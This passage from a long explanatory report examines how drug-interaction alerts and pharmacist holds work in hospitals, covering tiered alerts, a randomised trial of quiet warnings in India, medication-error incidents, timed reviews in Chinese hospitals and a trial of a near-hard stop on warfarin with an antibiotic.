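The explanations are compatible, and one probably leads to another. Irrelevant alerts give doctors good reason to override, and after hundreds of correct overrides they may stop checking whether the next alert is different. Training or reminding staff to pay attention to holds is therefore unlikely to be enough while most alerts they receive are irrelevant. Removing repeat alerts for patients whose condition and doses haven't changed is a sensible first step under any of these explanations.

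### Two hospitals, with and without severity tiers

Hospitals can also make serious alerts look and behave differently from minor ones. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service from February 2004 to February 2005. One hospital sorted its alerts into three tiers. The most severe were hard stops, the middle tier interrupted the doctor but allowed an override, and the mildest only displayed information. The other did not vary its alerts by severity.

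| Severity | Accepted, hospital with tiers | Accepted, hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The acceptance rate was 100% at the hospital with tiers because doctors could not override a hard stop. At the hospital without tiers it was 34%, so doctors there proceeded with about two-thirds of the combinations that the other hospital considered too dangerous to allow. The middle tier is the most useful comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted almost three times as many. One possible reason is that doctors take alerts more seriously when they see fewer trivial ones.

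The study included 71,350 alerts, but it compared only two hospitals, which were not randomly assigned to their alert systems. They differed in staff, patients, ordering software and probably in how they had introduced alerts to doctors. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and more alerts from the same two hospitals wouldn't rule that out. A trial would have randomly assigned many wards or hospitals to use tiers or not. Even comparing one hospital before and after it introduced tiers would have kept more of these factors constant.

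Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a doctor who accepts an alert may replace a useful drug with a worse one. The study did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm. Records from Shanghai show a similar pattern, with more interceptions at higher alert levels, but again without random assignment.

### A warning that requires no response

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that a digital system had cut prescribing errors by 8.6% among about 1,700 doctors in India. The primary paper, *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026), is from Nanyang Business School in Singapore and the Indian records company HealthPlix. It describes a randomised field experiment, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two hospitals. But the experiment took place in single-doctor outpatient clinics, and no pharmacist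 reviewed or held the prescriptions as part of it.

HealthPlix randomly assigned 473 doctors to see interaction warnings and 1,228 to continue without them. The experiment ran from June 30 to July 31, 2022, after nearly three months of baseline records. When a doctor in the first group prescribed two drugs with a major interaction, the software highlighted the earlier drug in light red and put a warning sign beside the later one. A line at the bottom of the screen named the interacting ingredients. The doctor could carry on without clicking anything.

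Before launch, the company tested the warnings with a small group of doctors, whom the researchers left out of the analysis. Because of these doctors' feedback, the company added a note that the warnings would not appear on the printed prescription. Without the note, doctors might have changed a prescription to avoid embarrassment in front of the patient rather than because they thought it was dangerous.

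At baseline, doctors in the warning group prescribed an average of 2.16 interacting pairs a day. The warnings reduced this by 0.186 relative to the other group, or about one fewer pair every five working days. This is a reduction of about 9%, with an uncertainty range of about 4% to 13%. The number of medicines per doctor did not change significantly, so doctors were not simply prescribing less.

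The reduction stayed fairly steady in each week of the experiment. It also appeared in prescriptions from which doctors had not removed a flagged drug, which suggests they were learning to avoid some combinations in advance. Interacting pairs that the software had not already flagged also became less common. These results are some evidence against rapid desensitisation. The conditions were favourable, though, because the software showed only major interactions and a typical doctor would have seen about two a day. The experiment also lasted only a month, which is too short to show what happens after a year.

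After an 8.6% fall, more than nine in ten of the interacting pairs remained. Shao and colleagues counted every major pair in the company's database as an error, but some of those prescriptions may have been reasonable. The remaining pairs therefore don't necessarily show that the warnings failed, and the reduction can't be read as an 8.6% fall in harm. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the warnings could save 134 lives and US$4.8 million in hospital costs a year, but they did not observe fewer deaths, and the rate at which patients returned to the clinic did not change.

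The comparison group saw no warnings, so the experiment shows that a quiet warning works better than none. It did not compare quiet warnings with pop-ups or holds. Readers could easily miss this because the paper opens with criticism of alerts that force doctors to respond.

Some press coverage overstated the evidence. In *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई*, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) called the system AI, but the software looked up drug pairs in a database. The newspaper also reported that the system had corrected 2.8 million prescriptions, but that is the number of prescriptions in the analysis, including those by doctors who saw no warnings. It said that doctors with heavy workloads benefited most, whereas Shao and colleagues found no significant difference by workload, which is consistent with what Ancker and colleagues found for reminders.

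### Three incidents

Bone (2026), in *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?*, cites an estimate that medication errors in England cause 712 deaths a year and contribute to another 1,708. This national total doesn't show how many of the errors triggered a warning that someone dismissed, but investigators, courts and journalists have reconstructed some individual cases step by step.

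Only the first of the three cases below involved a drug interaction. The San Francisco case was a dose error, and the Vanderbilt case was a mix-up between two drugs. They are still useful because each shows a different way a hold could fail.

#### New York, 1984: an interaction at night

Libby Zion came to New York Hospital on the night of March 4, 1984, with a fever and jerking movements. The doctors who admitted her knew she took phenelzine, a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, and gave her meperidine to control the shaking. When she became more agitated, nurses called the intern, a first-year trainee covering about 40 patients, who ordered restraints and a sedating drug by phone. A more senior trainee was asleep in a nearby building, where staff could page him, and the family's doctor was supervising from home. Zion's temperature rose to about 42°C, and she died the next morning.

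The hospital had no software to check the order. The staff on duty relied mainly on their own knowledge and on printed drug references, which listed the interaction. After the patient had received the drug, the nurses asked for help with her agitation, but the intern did not return to examine her.

A hold before the injection would probably have helped. Even a crude rule could have matched meperidine with phenelzine, and the delay would have done little harm because other treatments for shaking were available. But releasing the order automatically at a deadline would have been dangerous with this combination. An escalation list of the intern, the senior trainee and the family doctor would have sent the order back to the team already treating her, whereas a pharmacist would have checked it independently.

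The cause of Zion's death remains disputed, so stopping the meperidine might not have saved her. In 1995 a civil jury found three doctors negligent over the drug, but it assigned half of the responsibility to Zion because it believed she had taken cocaine, which her family denied. New York State responded by limiting trainees' working hours and requiring closer supervision. Those changes address a shortage of attentive staff at night, which software can't fix by sending more messages.

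#### San Francisco, 2013: a dose error, not an interaction

The second case involves the same antibiotic as the warfarin example, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructs it in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). A 16-year-old boy with a rare immune disease took one tablet twice a day to prevent infections. When he came to the university's children's hospital for a procedure, he received 38½ tablets in a single dose.

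The patient weighed 38.6 kg, and the software defaulted to dosing by weight for patients under 40 kg. A trainee doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. Because each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the pharmacist asked her to change the order to 160 mg. She typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram, and the software calculated a dose of more than 6,000 mg.

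Several checks then failed. The software warned the doctor of an overdose, and she dismissed the alert. The pharmacist also received an alert and approved the order, apparently believing they had just fixed it. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but when she scanned the barcodes, the system confirmed that she was following the order. Hours after taking the tablets, the boy had a seizure and briefly stopped breathing, but he survived.

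This order had already gone through verification, which is very close to a hold, and the pharmacist had responded quickly. A hold sent to the same pharmacist might have received the same answer. According to Wachter, pharmacists there were getting pop-up alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and the alert for this enormous overdose looked much like the alert for a trivial one.

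A hard stop for extreme doses would have been more likely to prevent the overdose, especially if it required a second pharmacist to approve the order. The software could also have shown the reviewer the dose as "38½ tablets", which is harder to overlook than a figure in milligrams per kilogram. The drug was preventive, so holding the order until someone checked it properly would have done little harm. Wachter reports that the hospital had chosen not to set maximum doses in its software, partly because many of its patients had rare diseases or were in research studies and legitimately needed unusual doses. A limit far above any plausible dose would rarely have interfered with their care.

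#### Vanderbilt, 2017: the wrong drug, not an interaction

In December 2017, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey was due for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Because she was anxious about the enclosed space, a doctor ordered midazolam, a sedative sold under the brand name Versed. A nurse typed "VE" into a dispensing cabinet, but the cabinet listed the order under the generic name, so she found no match in Murphey's profile. She then used the override function, searched a wider list and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Staff found Murphey unresponsive in the imaging area, and she died the next day.

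The original order was correct, and federal investigators found that a pharmacist had verified it before the nurse reached the cabinet. But the nurse took out vecuronium, which nobody had ordered for this patient, and nobody asked a pharmacist about it. She went ahead despite warnings on the cabinet and on the vial, whose cap identified the contents as a paralysing agent. The imaging area had no barcode scanner that could have caught the mismatch.

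Holding the order would have made no difference, or would have made matters worse by giving staff another reason to bypass the pharmacy. A block on the cabinet drawer could have worked if it released a paralysing drug only when the patient had a verified order for it or a second clinician confirmed an emergency. The emergency exception matters because some units need such drugs immediately to put in a breathing tube. This patient was waiting for a scan, so there was time to phone the pharmacy.

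The nurse later told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day at that time, even to obtain bags of fluid. A new record system had recently caused problems at the cabinets. If that is accurate, an override was no longer a useful sign of an emergency, much as alerts stop being useful when most of them are irrelevant. A court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022 and sentenced her to probation. A hospital can use the cabinet's log to find out how often its other nurses were doing the same thing, which it can't learn by blaming one person.

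Alert logs show how often staff dismiss warnings, but not why. In the San Francisco hospital's log, the doctor's and the pharmacist's responses would have been two more dismissed alerts among many thousands. Incident reports can explain the causes, but they leave out cases in which someone dismissed a warning and no harm followed, so they can't show what share of dangerous orders a hold would stop. A hospital can partly connect the two sources by checking, after every serious drug injury, whether an alert appeared and who responded, and by reviewing the charts for a random sample of overrides from the same period.

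## What happened where held orders had a time limit

Some Chinese hospitals release a held order if a pharmacist doesn't respond within a time limit, and their records are the most direct evidence of how timed release works in practice. The limit is typically a minute or less, because in an outpatient clinic the doctor and patient are both waiting.

### Thirty seconds in Shanghai

The most detailed account comes from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the hospital's roughly 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions from 2024. Rule-based software checked each prescription as the doctor issued it and sent those that met the rules straight to payment and dispensing. It flagged 123,914 prescriptions (4.8%) at one of three levels.

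| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

A pharmacist sees only warnings, and only after the doctor has written a reason for keeping the prescription. The process then runs as follows:

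1. If no pharmacist is online, the hospital issues the prescription on the strength of the doctor's reason.
2. If a pharmacist is online, the software holds the prescription and the pharmacist has 30 seconds to respond.
3. If the pharmacist approves it or doesn't respond, the software releases it.
4. If the pharmacist refuses, the doctor can revise the prescription and resubmit it, or reject the refusal, write another reason and issue it anyway.

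The pharmacist's refusal is therefore not final. Only the mandatory level is a hard stop, and it doesn't involve a pharmacist. Even at that level, 106 prescriptions went out, which the described workflow doesn't account for.

"Stopped" means the hospital did not issue the prescription after review. Doctors revised 86% of the stopped prescriptions, so most of these patients probably received a corrected prescription rather than nothing.

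The rise from 1% to 97% is partly built into the rules, since doctors don't have to respond to a reminder and can respond to a mandatory alert only by revising the order. The alert levels also cover different problems. The hospital had downgraded alerts about unsuitable indications (the reasons for using a drug) to reminders, but kept most dose and quantity problems at the warning level. A doctor who ignores a reminder about an indication might still correct a wrong dose after a reminder.

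### What the pharmacists changed

Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 prescriptions during the year, or 1.1% of those flagged.

| Outcome of the review | Prescriptions | Issued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved | 868 | 839 |
| Pharmacist refused, doctor accepted | 160 | 23 |
| Pharmacist refused, doctor rejected the refusal | 60 | 58 |
| No answer within 30 seconds | 295 | 221 |

(The hospital recorded one more refusal under a separate heading and did not issue that prescription.)

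About 21% of the reviews timed out. There were fewer than four reviews a day on average, so a long queue probably wasn't the cause unless the reviews came in bursts. More likely, the pharmacist was doing something else when the request appeared.

Under the workflow, a prescription goes ahead after a time-out, yet 74 of the 295 that timed out were not issued. Tang and colleagues don't explain why. Some doctors will drop a prescription whatever the pharmacist does, but only 3.3% of approved prescriptions went unissued. At that rate, only about 10 of the timed-out prescriptions would have gone unissued. Doctors may have revised some while they waited, or pharmacists may have answered late. Because those 74 were not issued, the share of reviewed prescriptions that went out after a time-out was 16%, which is lower than the time-out rate.

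The pharmacists probably changed some decisions. The hospital stopped 17.6% of the prescriptions they reviewed and 33.2% of the rest, but a prescription reaches a pharmacist only after the doctor has decided to keep it. A fairer comparison is with unreviewed prescriptions for which the doctor wrote a reason. The hospital stopped only about 2.2% of those, assuming that every reviewed prescription carried a reason, as the workflow requires. The reviewed prescriptions may have differed in other ways, such as the time of day.

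### Moving the hold to the nurses' station

Reviewers have more time to check inpatient orders, because a nurse often won't give the drug until some time after the doctor orders it. A hospital in Zhongshan, in southern China, made use of this delay. *住院医嘱前置审方异步模式的构建与实践效果* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the hospital's old and new ways of reviewing ward orders.

The hospital originally copied its outpatient process, synchronous review, in which the pharmacist checks the order while the doctor is placing it. In January 2023 it switched to asynchronous review. The order now goes to the nurses' station, where the software holds it if there is a problem, and the doctor can keep working while the pharmacist reviews it.

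| Measure | Synchronous, October–December 2022 | Asynchronous, January–September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem orders released because time ran out | 12.63% | 2.25% |
| Orders pharmacists reviewed each month | 412 | 1,154 |
| Orders changed after a pharmacist intervened | 75.39% | 80.86% |
| Orders wrongly stopped | 14.00% | 15.54% |

Pharmacists took significantly longer over each review. The abstract lists the time limit among the things the hospital compared but doesn't give the length of either limit. The result therefore supports giving inpatient reviewers more time but doesn't show how much they need.

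The monthly number of reviews nearly tripled, which makes the fall in timed releases more impressive but the small rise in the percentage of wrongly stopped orders less reassuring. If both percentages refer to the orders that pharmacists reviewed, wrongly stopped orders rose from about 58 a month to about 179, while timed releases fell from about 52 to about 26. Whether patients were better off overall depends on how long the wrongly stopped orders waited and how urgently patients needed those drugs.

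The hospital also expanded the software's main review modules from five to nine, so pharmacists judged a different mix of orders in each period. Some of the change in the error rates could come from the new modules.

### Limits of 20 to 60 seconds

Other hospitals and clinics describe similar limits but say less about what happens when a pharmacist misses them. *A Survey of Prescription Errors in Paediatric Outpatients in Multi-Primary Care Settings* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 13 community health centres in Guangzhou that had few pharmacists of their own. The software there returned some prescriptions to the doctor and sent others to pharmacists at large hospitals, who had 20 seconds to respond.

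In Lianshui, a county in eastern China, one review centre serves 30 institutions and 329 village clinics. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *基于医共体模式开展区域审方的实践与成效* that the centre allows 30 seconds for each manual review, citing earlier research that found this to be the best limit. Doctors write most prescriptions in the morning, so a longer limit would hold up their work, while a shorter one would leave pharmacists too little time to intervene.

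A Guangxi hospital applies a time limit to ward orders too. *Drug closed-loop management system using mobile technology* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of three pharmacists and a review that takes no more than 40 seconds. It measures how much faster dispensing became with tablets and trolleys, so its results don't show whether the review worked. *Establishment, maintenance and application effect analysis of the prescription pre-review system* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that pharmacists in Kunming respond within 60 seconds.

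| Study and place | Time limit | If the pharmacist doesn't answer | If the doctor disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Shanghai | 30 seconds | Prescription goes ahead | Doctor can write a reason and proceed |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, Zhongshan | Not stated | Order goes ahead | Not stated |
| Tan and colleagues, Guangzhou | 20 seconds | Not stated | Doctor can reply with a comment |
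| Sun, Zhou and colleagues, Lianshui | 30 seconds | Not stated | Doctor can sign again for some prescriptions |
| Wei and colleagues, Guangxi | 40 seconds | Not stated | Doctor can sign again and proceed |
| Zhou and colleagues, Kunming | 60 seconds | Not stated | Doctor must revise after a refusal |

Only Shanghai and Zhongshan report how often held orders reached the time limit. Without that figure, a hospital can't tell whether its limit gets orders reviewed quickly or just releases them without review.

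### What a pharmacist can do in half a minute

A pharmacist can spot a problem in half a minute if it is visible in the prescription itself. Sun, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a clinic that prescribed two penicillin-type antibiotics together for an upper respiratory infection, a duplication the pharmacist can see from the drug names alone.

Pharmacists can't judge many interactions from the prescription alone. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders*, describe a typical difficulty at a hospital in Chengdu. If a patient arrives with bleeding in the gut, the diagnosis stays in the record after the bleeding stops, and the software keeps flagging certain painkillers. The pharmacist has to read the notes to find out whether the warning still applies. A pharmacist would also have to read the notes to judge the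 order for the woman on warfarin.

Doctors in Zhongshan were also less willing to change orders over unsuitable drug combinations. They changed 61% of the orders that pharmacists questioned for this reason, compared with 81% of all questioned orders. Such orders are harder to settle with a short message, and some of the doctors were probably right to keep theirs unchanged.

A limit this short also works only if someone is watching the screen. Pharmacists in Shanghai answered 79% of requests within 30 seconds. The reviewer in the earlier worked example takes ten minutes on average and would answer only about 5% of holds that quickly. A hospital that copied the limit and sent its holds to an on-call physician's phone would release nearly all of them unread.

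The outpatient limits do more to keep the clinic moving than to protect the patient's treatment. Someone collecting a nasal spray for hay fever could safely wait ten minutes, and the deadline formula would allow that if it gave no weight to the doctor's time or the queue. None of these studies checked whether pharmacists' quick approvals were correct, so they can't show how much the short limit reduces accuracy.

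### Nights and holidays

In Shanghai, far more prescriptions probably skipped review because no pharmacist was online than because the 30-second limit ran out. In 2024 the hospital issued about 23,900 prescriptions with a doctor's written reason that no pharmacist had reviewed, and 221 after a time-out. Tang and colleagues don't report when pharmacists were online, but the workflow they describe has no other way for so many prescriptions to skip review.

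Under these rules, the doctor treating the woman on warfarin could write "will monitor INR" at 10 p.m. and the antibiotic order would go ahead at once. The same rules would be far more dangerous for meperidine with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. Unless the pharmacist who hands out the drug does a proper check, off-hours release also appears to conflict with the Chinese government's 2018 standard, which forbids dispensing before review.

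Staffing varies at other hospitals. Kunming's five reviewing pharmacists work in shifts around the clock except on public holidays. At a children's hospital in Chongqing, four pharmacists review prescriptions from 8:00 to 17:30 every day, as Yang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-prescription review system improves prescription safety, efficiency, and cost-effectiveness in pediatric outpatients*.

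Chengdu deals with the gaps partly by not relying on pharmacists for every problem. Its software sorts alerts by colour, with black the most serious and red next.

| Problem | Black alert | Red alert |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, wrong route, wrong frequency | Automatic block | Automatic block |
| Drug interaction or contraindication | Pharmacist reviews | Doctor sees a reminder |
| Dose range or repeated medication | Pharmacist reviews | Pharmacist reviews |

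Only the doctor can clear an automatic block, by correcting the order. Qin and colleagues explain that most wrong routes and frequencies were oversights, and that automatic blocks stop these orders even when pharmacists are offline. Blocking makes sense for these errors because the correction is usually obvious. Blocking orders because of a recorded allergy is riskier. In the Alabama records, most allergy alerts were for drugs that patients had already received, and if Chengdu's allergy records are similar, its software will block some useful drugs.

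The Chengdu hospital relies on pharmacists to judge drug interactions, among other problems, so interactions are more likely to go unchecked when no pharmacist is online. Each month, its pharmacists retrospectively assess about 3,000 patient records, including orders that the software flagged while they were offline. These monthly reviews can reveal a bad rule or a careless department, but they will often come too late to help the patient.

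### Most flags were not about interactions

These studies say less about drug interactions than their size suggests. In Shanghai, interactions have no category of their own and can make up at most the 17% of flags listed as "others". At Beijing Jishuitan Hospital, *某院门急诊处方前置审核系统不合理医嘱拦截情况分析* attributes 72% of flagged orders to unsuitable indications and 14% to duplicate drugs, with interactions somewhere in the rest. Tan and colleagues count 123 interactions among 2,890 errors in children's prescriptions, or 4.3%. (Their abstract gives 0.8%, which in their table is the share for drugs with opposing effects.)

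Kunming is the exception. Interactions made up about 60% of outpatient alerts there in January 2023, calculated from the monthly counts that Zhou and colleagues report. But most alerts there were at levels 3 to 5, which don't require a pharmacist. Level 3 covers combinations that may change drug concentrations or prolong clotting time, and the software records these without showing them to the doctor. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fits that description, although the hospital may have given the pair a stricter rule. Interactions that could have severe consequences are at level 6, where the doctor must revise the order or convince a pharmacist.

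No study in this group reports how often a pharmacist failed to answer in time when an order was held for a drug interaction. The hospital with the most interaction alerts held few of the orders that triggered them. Another hospital had the best data on time-outs but didn't count interactions separately.

### How a rule change looks like safer prescribing

Hospitals kept changing their rules while they measured the results. In Shanghai, one correction accounts for much of the year's total. The ordering software entered a default dose of 2 for mometasone, a steroid nasal spray, meaning two sprays in each nostril. The screening software interpreted this as two sprays in total, one in each nostril, which is the right dose for a child aged 3 to 11. Children that age could therefore receive twice the recommended dose without an alert.

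Pharmacists noticed the mismatch and corrected the rule on April 15, 2024. Alerts about the spray's dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year the hospital stopped 15,113 of these prescriptions, 37% of all the prescriptions it stopped. The correction was worthwhile, but many of those stops may have come from one bad default, which the hospital could also have fixed in the ordering software.

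In Chengdu, by contrast, the software flagged 547,499 ward orders in 2022 and 79,514 in 2024, out of roughly 2.1 million each year. The share of flagged orders that doctors changed rose from 8.6% to 31.9%. Qin and colleagues present this as a marked improvement in prescribing. However, those percentages imply that doctors changed about 47,000 flagged orders in 2022 and only about 25,000 in 2024. Most of the improvement therefore came from orders that the software no longer flagged. Doctors may have learned to write better orders, but the software may also have flagged fewer because the hospital had customised about 90,000 rules by the end of 2024. The study can't separate these two effects.

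*云浮市人民医院处方前置审核系统推行运行中的问题及优化实践效果分析* compares five months before and after staff at a hospital in Yunfu revised the review system's rules. The share of prescriptions on which the system intervened fell from 33.5% to 17.7%, yet successful interventions rose slightly, from 3.8 to 3.9 per 100 prescriptions, so the alerts removed were apparently mostly useless. *基于循证证据的麻醉科处方前置审核规则精细化设置及效果评价* reports a similar pattern for anaesthesia orders in Qingdao, with fewer pop-ups and pharmacist reviews and more changes by doctors.

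Fewer alerts should also make short limits easier to meet. In Lianshui, flagged prescriptions fell from 17,234 in November 2024 to 4,464 in April 2025, even though clinics wrote 70% more prescriptions. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every flag would have taken about 144 hours in November and 37 hours in April.

### Delays and harm

Holding prescriptions doesn't seem to have slowed dispensing at the Chongqing children's hospital. The average time from prescription to dispensing fell from 19.59 minutes in 2019, before the review system, to 16.33 minutes in 2020, and stayed near 16 minutes through 2023. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to correcting prescriptions earlier, which spared families a trip back from the pharmacy to the clinic. They acknowledge that they didn't account for the effect of online payment, which was spreading at the time. The pandemic may also have shortened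 queues from 2020.

The measure may also miss delays caused by the review, because it starts when the patient receives the prescription and the review comes before that. If a pharmacist held a prescription for five minutes while the family sat with the doctor, the measure might not include those minutes.

None of the studies followed patients to see whether fewer came to harm. Tang and colleagues report that the share of rational prescriptions rose from 95.23% to 96.79%, but both figures are for 2024, and the second leaves out the prescriptions that the hospital stopped. The software had labelled all of those irrational, so removing them would raise the percentage even if every label were wrong.

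Claims about prevented injuries are estimates based on assumptions, because prescription records can't show injuries that never happened. Yang and colleagues assume that 2.2 of every 1,000 problems that doctors corrected would otherwise have injured a patient, and they value the more serious injuries at the cost of a hospital admission. Their estimated savings therefore grow whenever doctors correct more flagged problems. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *基于中心药房模式的县域医共体审方中心的构建与应用*, say that review centres at 35 pilot sites in Shandong stopped 3.46 million unsuitable prescriptions and avoided about 600,000 drug injuries. That is 173 injuries per 1,000 stopped prescriptions, nearly 80 times the rate Yang and colleagues assumed in Chongqing.

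Most of these studies compare results before and after a hospital adopted its system. *应用中断时间序列模型分析处方前置审核及六西格玛管理模式对门诊处方合理率的干预效果* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design, tracking four years of results at Beijing Hospital to allow for any existing trend. The share of acceptable outpatient prescriptions had been steady at about 86.6% and rose by 9.8 percentage points in the month when every department began using the system. Such a sudden rise is hard to explain by gradual improvement, but it reflects the whole review system, including its alerts and rules as well as any holds. To isolate the effect of a hold, a hospital would have to show the same alert to comparable groups of doctors and block the order in only one group.

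## Randomised trials of blocking and selective alerts

In 2006, Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his team ran a trial similar to that test, with the same two drugs as in the warfarin example. They blocked orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for half of the clinicians at two hospitals. The block changed prescribing much more than the usual phone call from a pharmacist did. It also delayed treatment for four patients, and the trial ended early.

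### A near-hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, Strom considered the interaction between this pair one of the very few that research had shown to matter. The block tested in the trial was therefore well targeted.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers gave each of 1,981 clinicians a random number, ranked the list and assigned the first half to the block. Nearly all were trainee doctors, and the rest were nurse practitioners. The block applied if a clinician ordered the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, ordered warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic, or ordered both together. The clinician then saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order because of a significant interaction.

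Clinicians could get past the block by entering prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia (a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems) as the reason on the order, or by leaving the ordering system and phoning the pharmacist. The researchers therefore called it a "nearly" hard stop.

In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual safeguard. The main outcome was whether the clinician reordered the drug within 10 minutes of the alert it triggered. The researchers counted not reordering it as the desired response.

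| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within 10 minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

With the block, the adjusted odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth of those without it (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). At the upper end of the interval, the reduction would still be two-thirds.

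The 10-minute window probably makes the block look somewhat more effective than it was. A pop-up acts immediately, but a pharmacist has to notice the order and reach the doctor. If the pharmacist called 20 minutes after the order and the doctor then cancelled the antibiotic, the trial would still have counted that order as a failure of the usual safeguard.

### Why four patients went without a drug

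Two of the four patients had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Strom said the prescribers probably got distracted while ordering and never called the pharmacist.

The two antibiotic delays point to a gap in the exceptions. A doctor could unblock the drug on screen to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, but not to treat it or any other infection. Treatment is more urgent than prevention, but unblocking the drug for it took longer because someone had to remember to phone.

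The warfarin delays probably arose differently. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* quotes the trial's description of them as "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation". Hospital doctors often order warfarin one day at a time to adjust the dose to the latest INR. If a patient was taking both drugs, each new warfarin order could trigger the block, and one forgotten phone call would interrupt a treatment that the team thought was continuing. The reorders fit this explanation, since warfarin alone triggered 199 of the 211 alerts after which clinicians in either group reordered a drug within 10 minutes.

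The published accounts don't give enough detail to trace each patient's delay step by step, but the design shows where an order could get lost.

| Part of the process | What the trial provided | How a drug could be delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | One reason on screen, or a phone call | Treating an infection required the call |
| Handover | The prescriber had to contact the pharmacist | If the prescriber forgot, the pharmacist had nothing to act on |
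| Deadline | None described | A blocked order could go unnoticed for days |
| Escalation | None described | Nobody else learned that the patient was waiting |

This block differs from a hold during order verification mainly because the order never reached the pharmacist. A held order stays on the pharmacist's list, where software can time it and send it to someone else. The Philadelphia system stopped the prescriber from placing the order, so unless the prescriber called, nobody else had a reason to follow up. In the control group, the pharmacist had the order and was responsible for calling the prescriber.

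In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, doctors at an English hospital described the same kind of lapse. An alert about blood-clot risk appeared with every drug they prescribed. They couldn't complete the prescription until they did a risk assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. One doctor entered a batch of drugs, forgot to press the override button for one, and found out only when a colleague asked why the patient had no potassium replacement.

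The trial counted a response as a success if the doctor didn't reorder the original drug within 10 minutes, whether the doctor switched to a safer antibiotic or walked away and forgot. Some or all of the four delayed treatments may therefore be among the 111 successes.

Alert fatigue is an unlikely cause. Over the 188-day trial, clinicians in the blocked group together met the stop about once a day across two hospitals, and most of them never saw it. The stop concerned a real danger, but it still left patients untreated because it relied on one busy person to follow up.

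### Whether the delays hurt anyone

Accounts conflict on whether the block harmed patients. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four patients came to harm as a result, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom telling the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people". The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, lists "four adverse events encountered" as the reason the trial was stopped.

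Both statements can be true if Strom meant that patients went without treatment they needed, and the hospital meant that none suffered a lasting injury. Even if the four patients avoided injury, that doesn't show the delay was safe, because a three-day wait for the right antibiotic can kill someone with a serious infection.

David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, made a similar point in an editorial published with the trial. He was most concerned about the antibiotic delays, because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought that for patients with these infections, waiting was riskier than taking the two drugs together.

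In the warfarin example, by contrast, the woman's doctor could have replaced the antibiotic within a minute, and the block would have worked as intended. Whether the rule was helpful or dangerous depended on why the patient needed the drug, and the software was programmed to accept only one reason.

Four delays after 194 alerts is a rate of about 2%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 5%. The delays were detected through safety monitoring that the trial's ethics board had insisted on. The board had been worried about the group without the block, because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving clinicians with only the pharmacist's call might be unethical.

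After the trial, the hospitals dropped the block and went back to having pharmacists call (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016). About 300 patients a year there still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, such as in HIV care. Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, and gave the example of blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient. He also suggested that a simpler procedure might reduce the delays. The trial doesn't show whether a block that allowed more exceptions and automatically sent each blocked order to a pharmacist would have kept most of the benefit.

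### Asking for a reason instead of blocking

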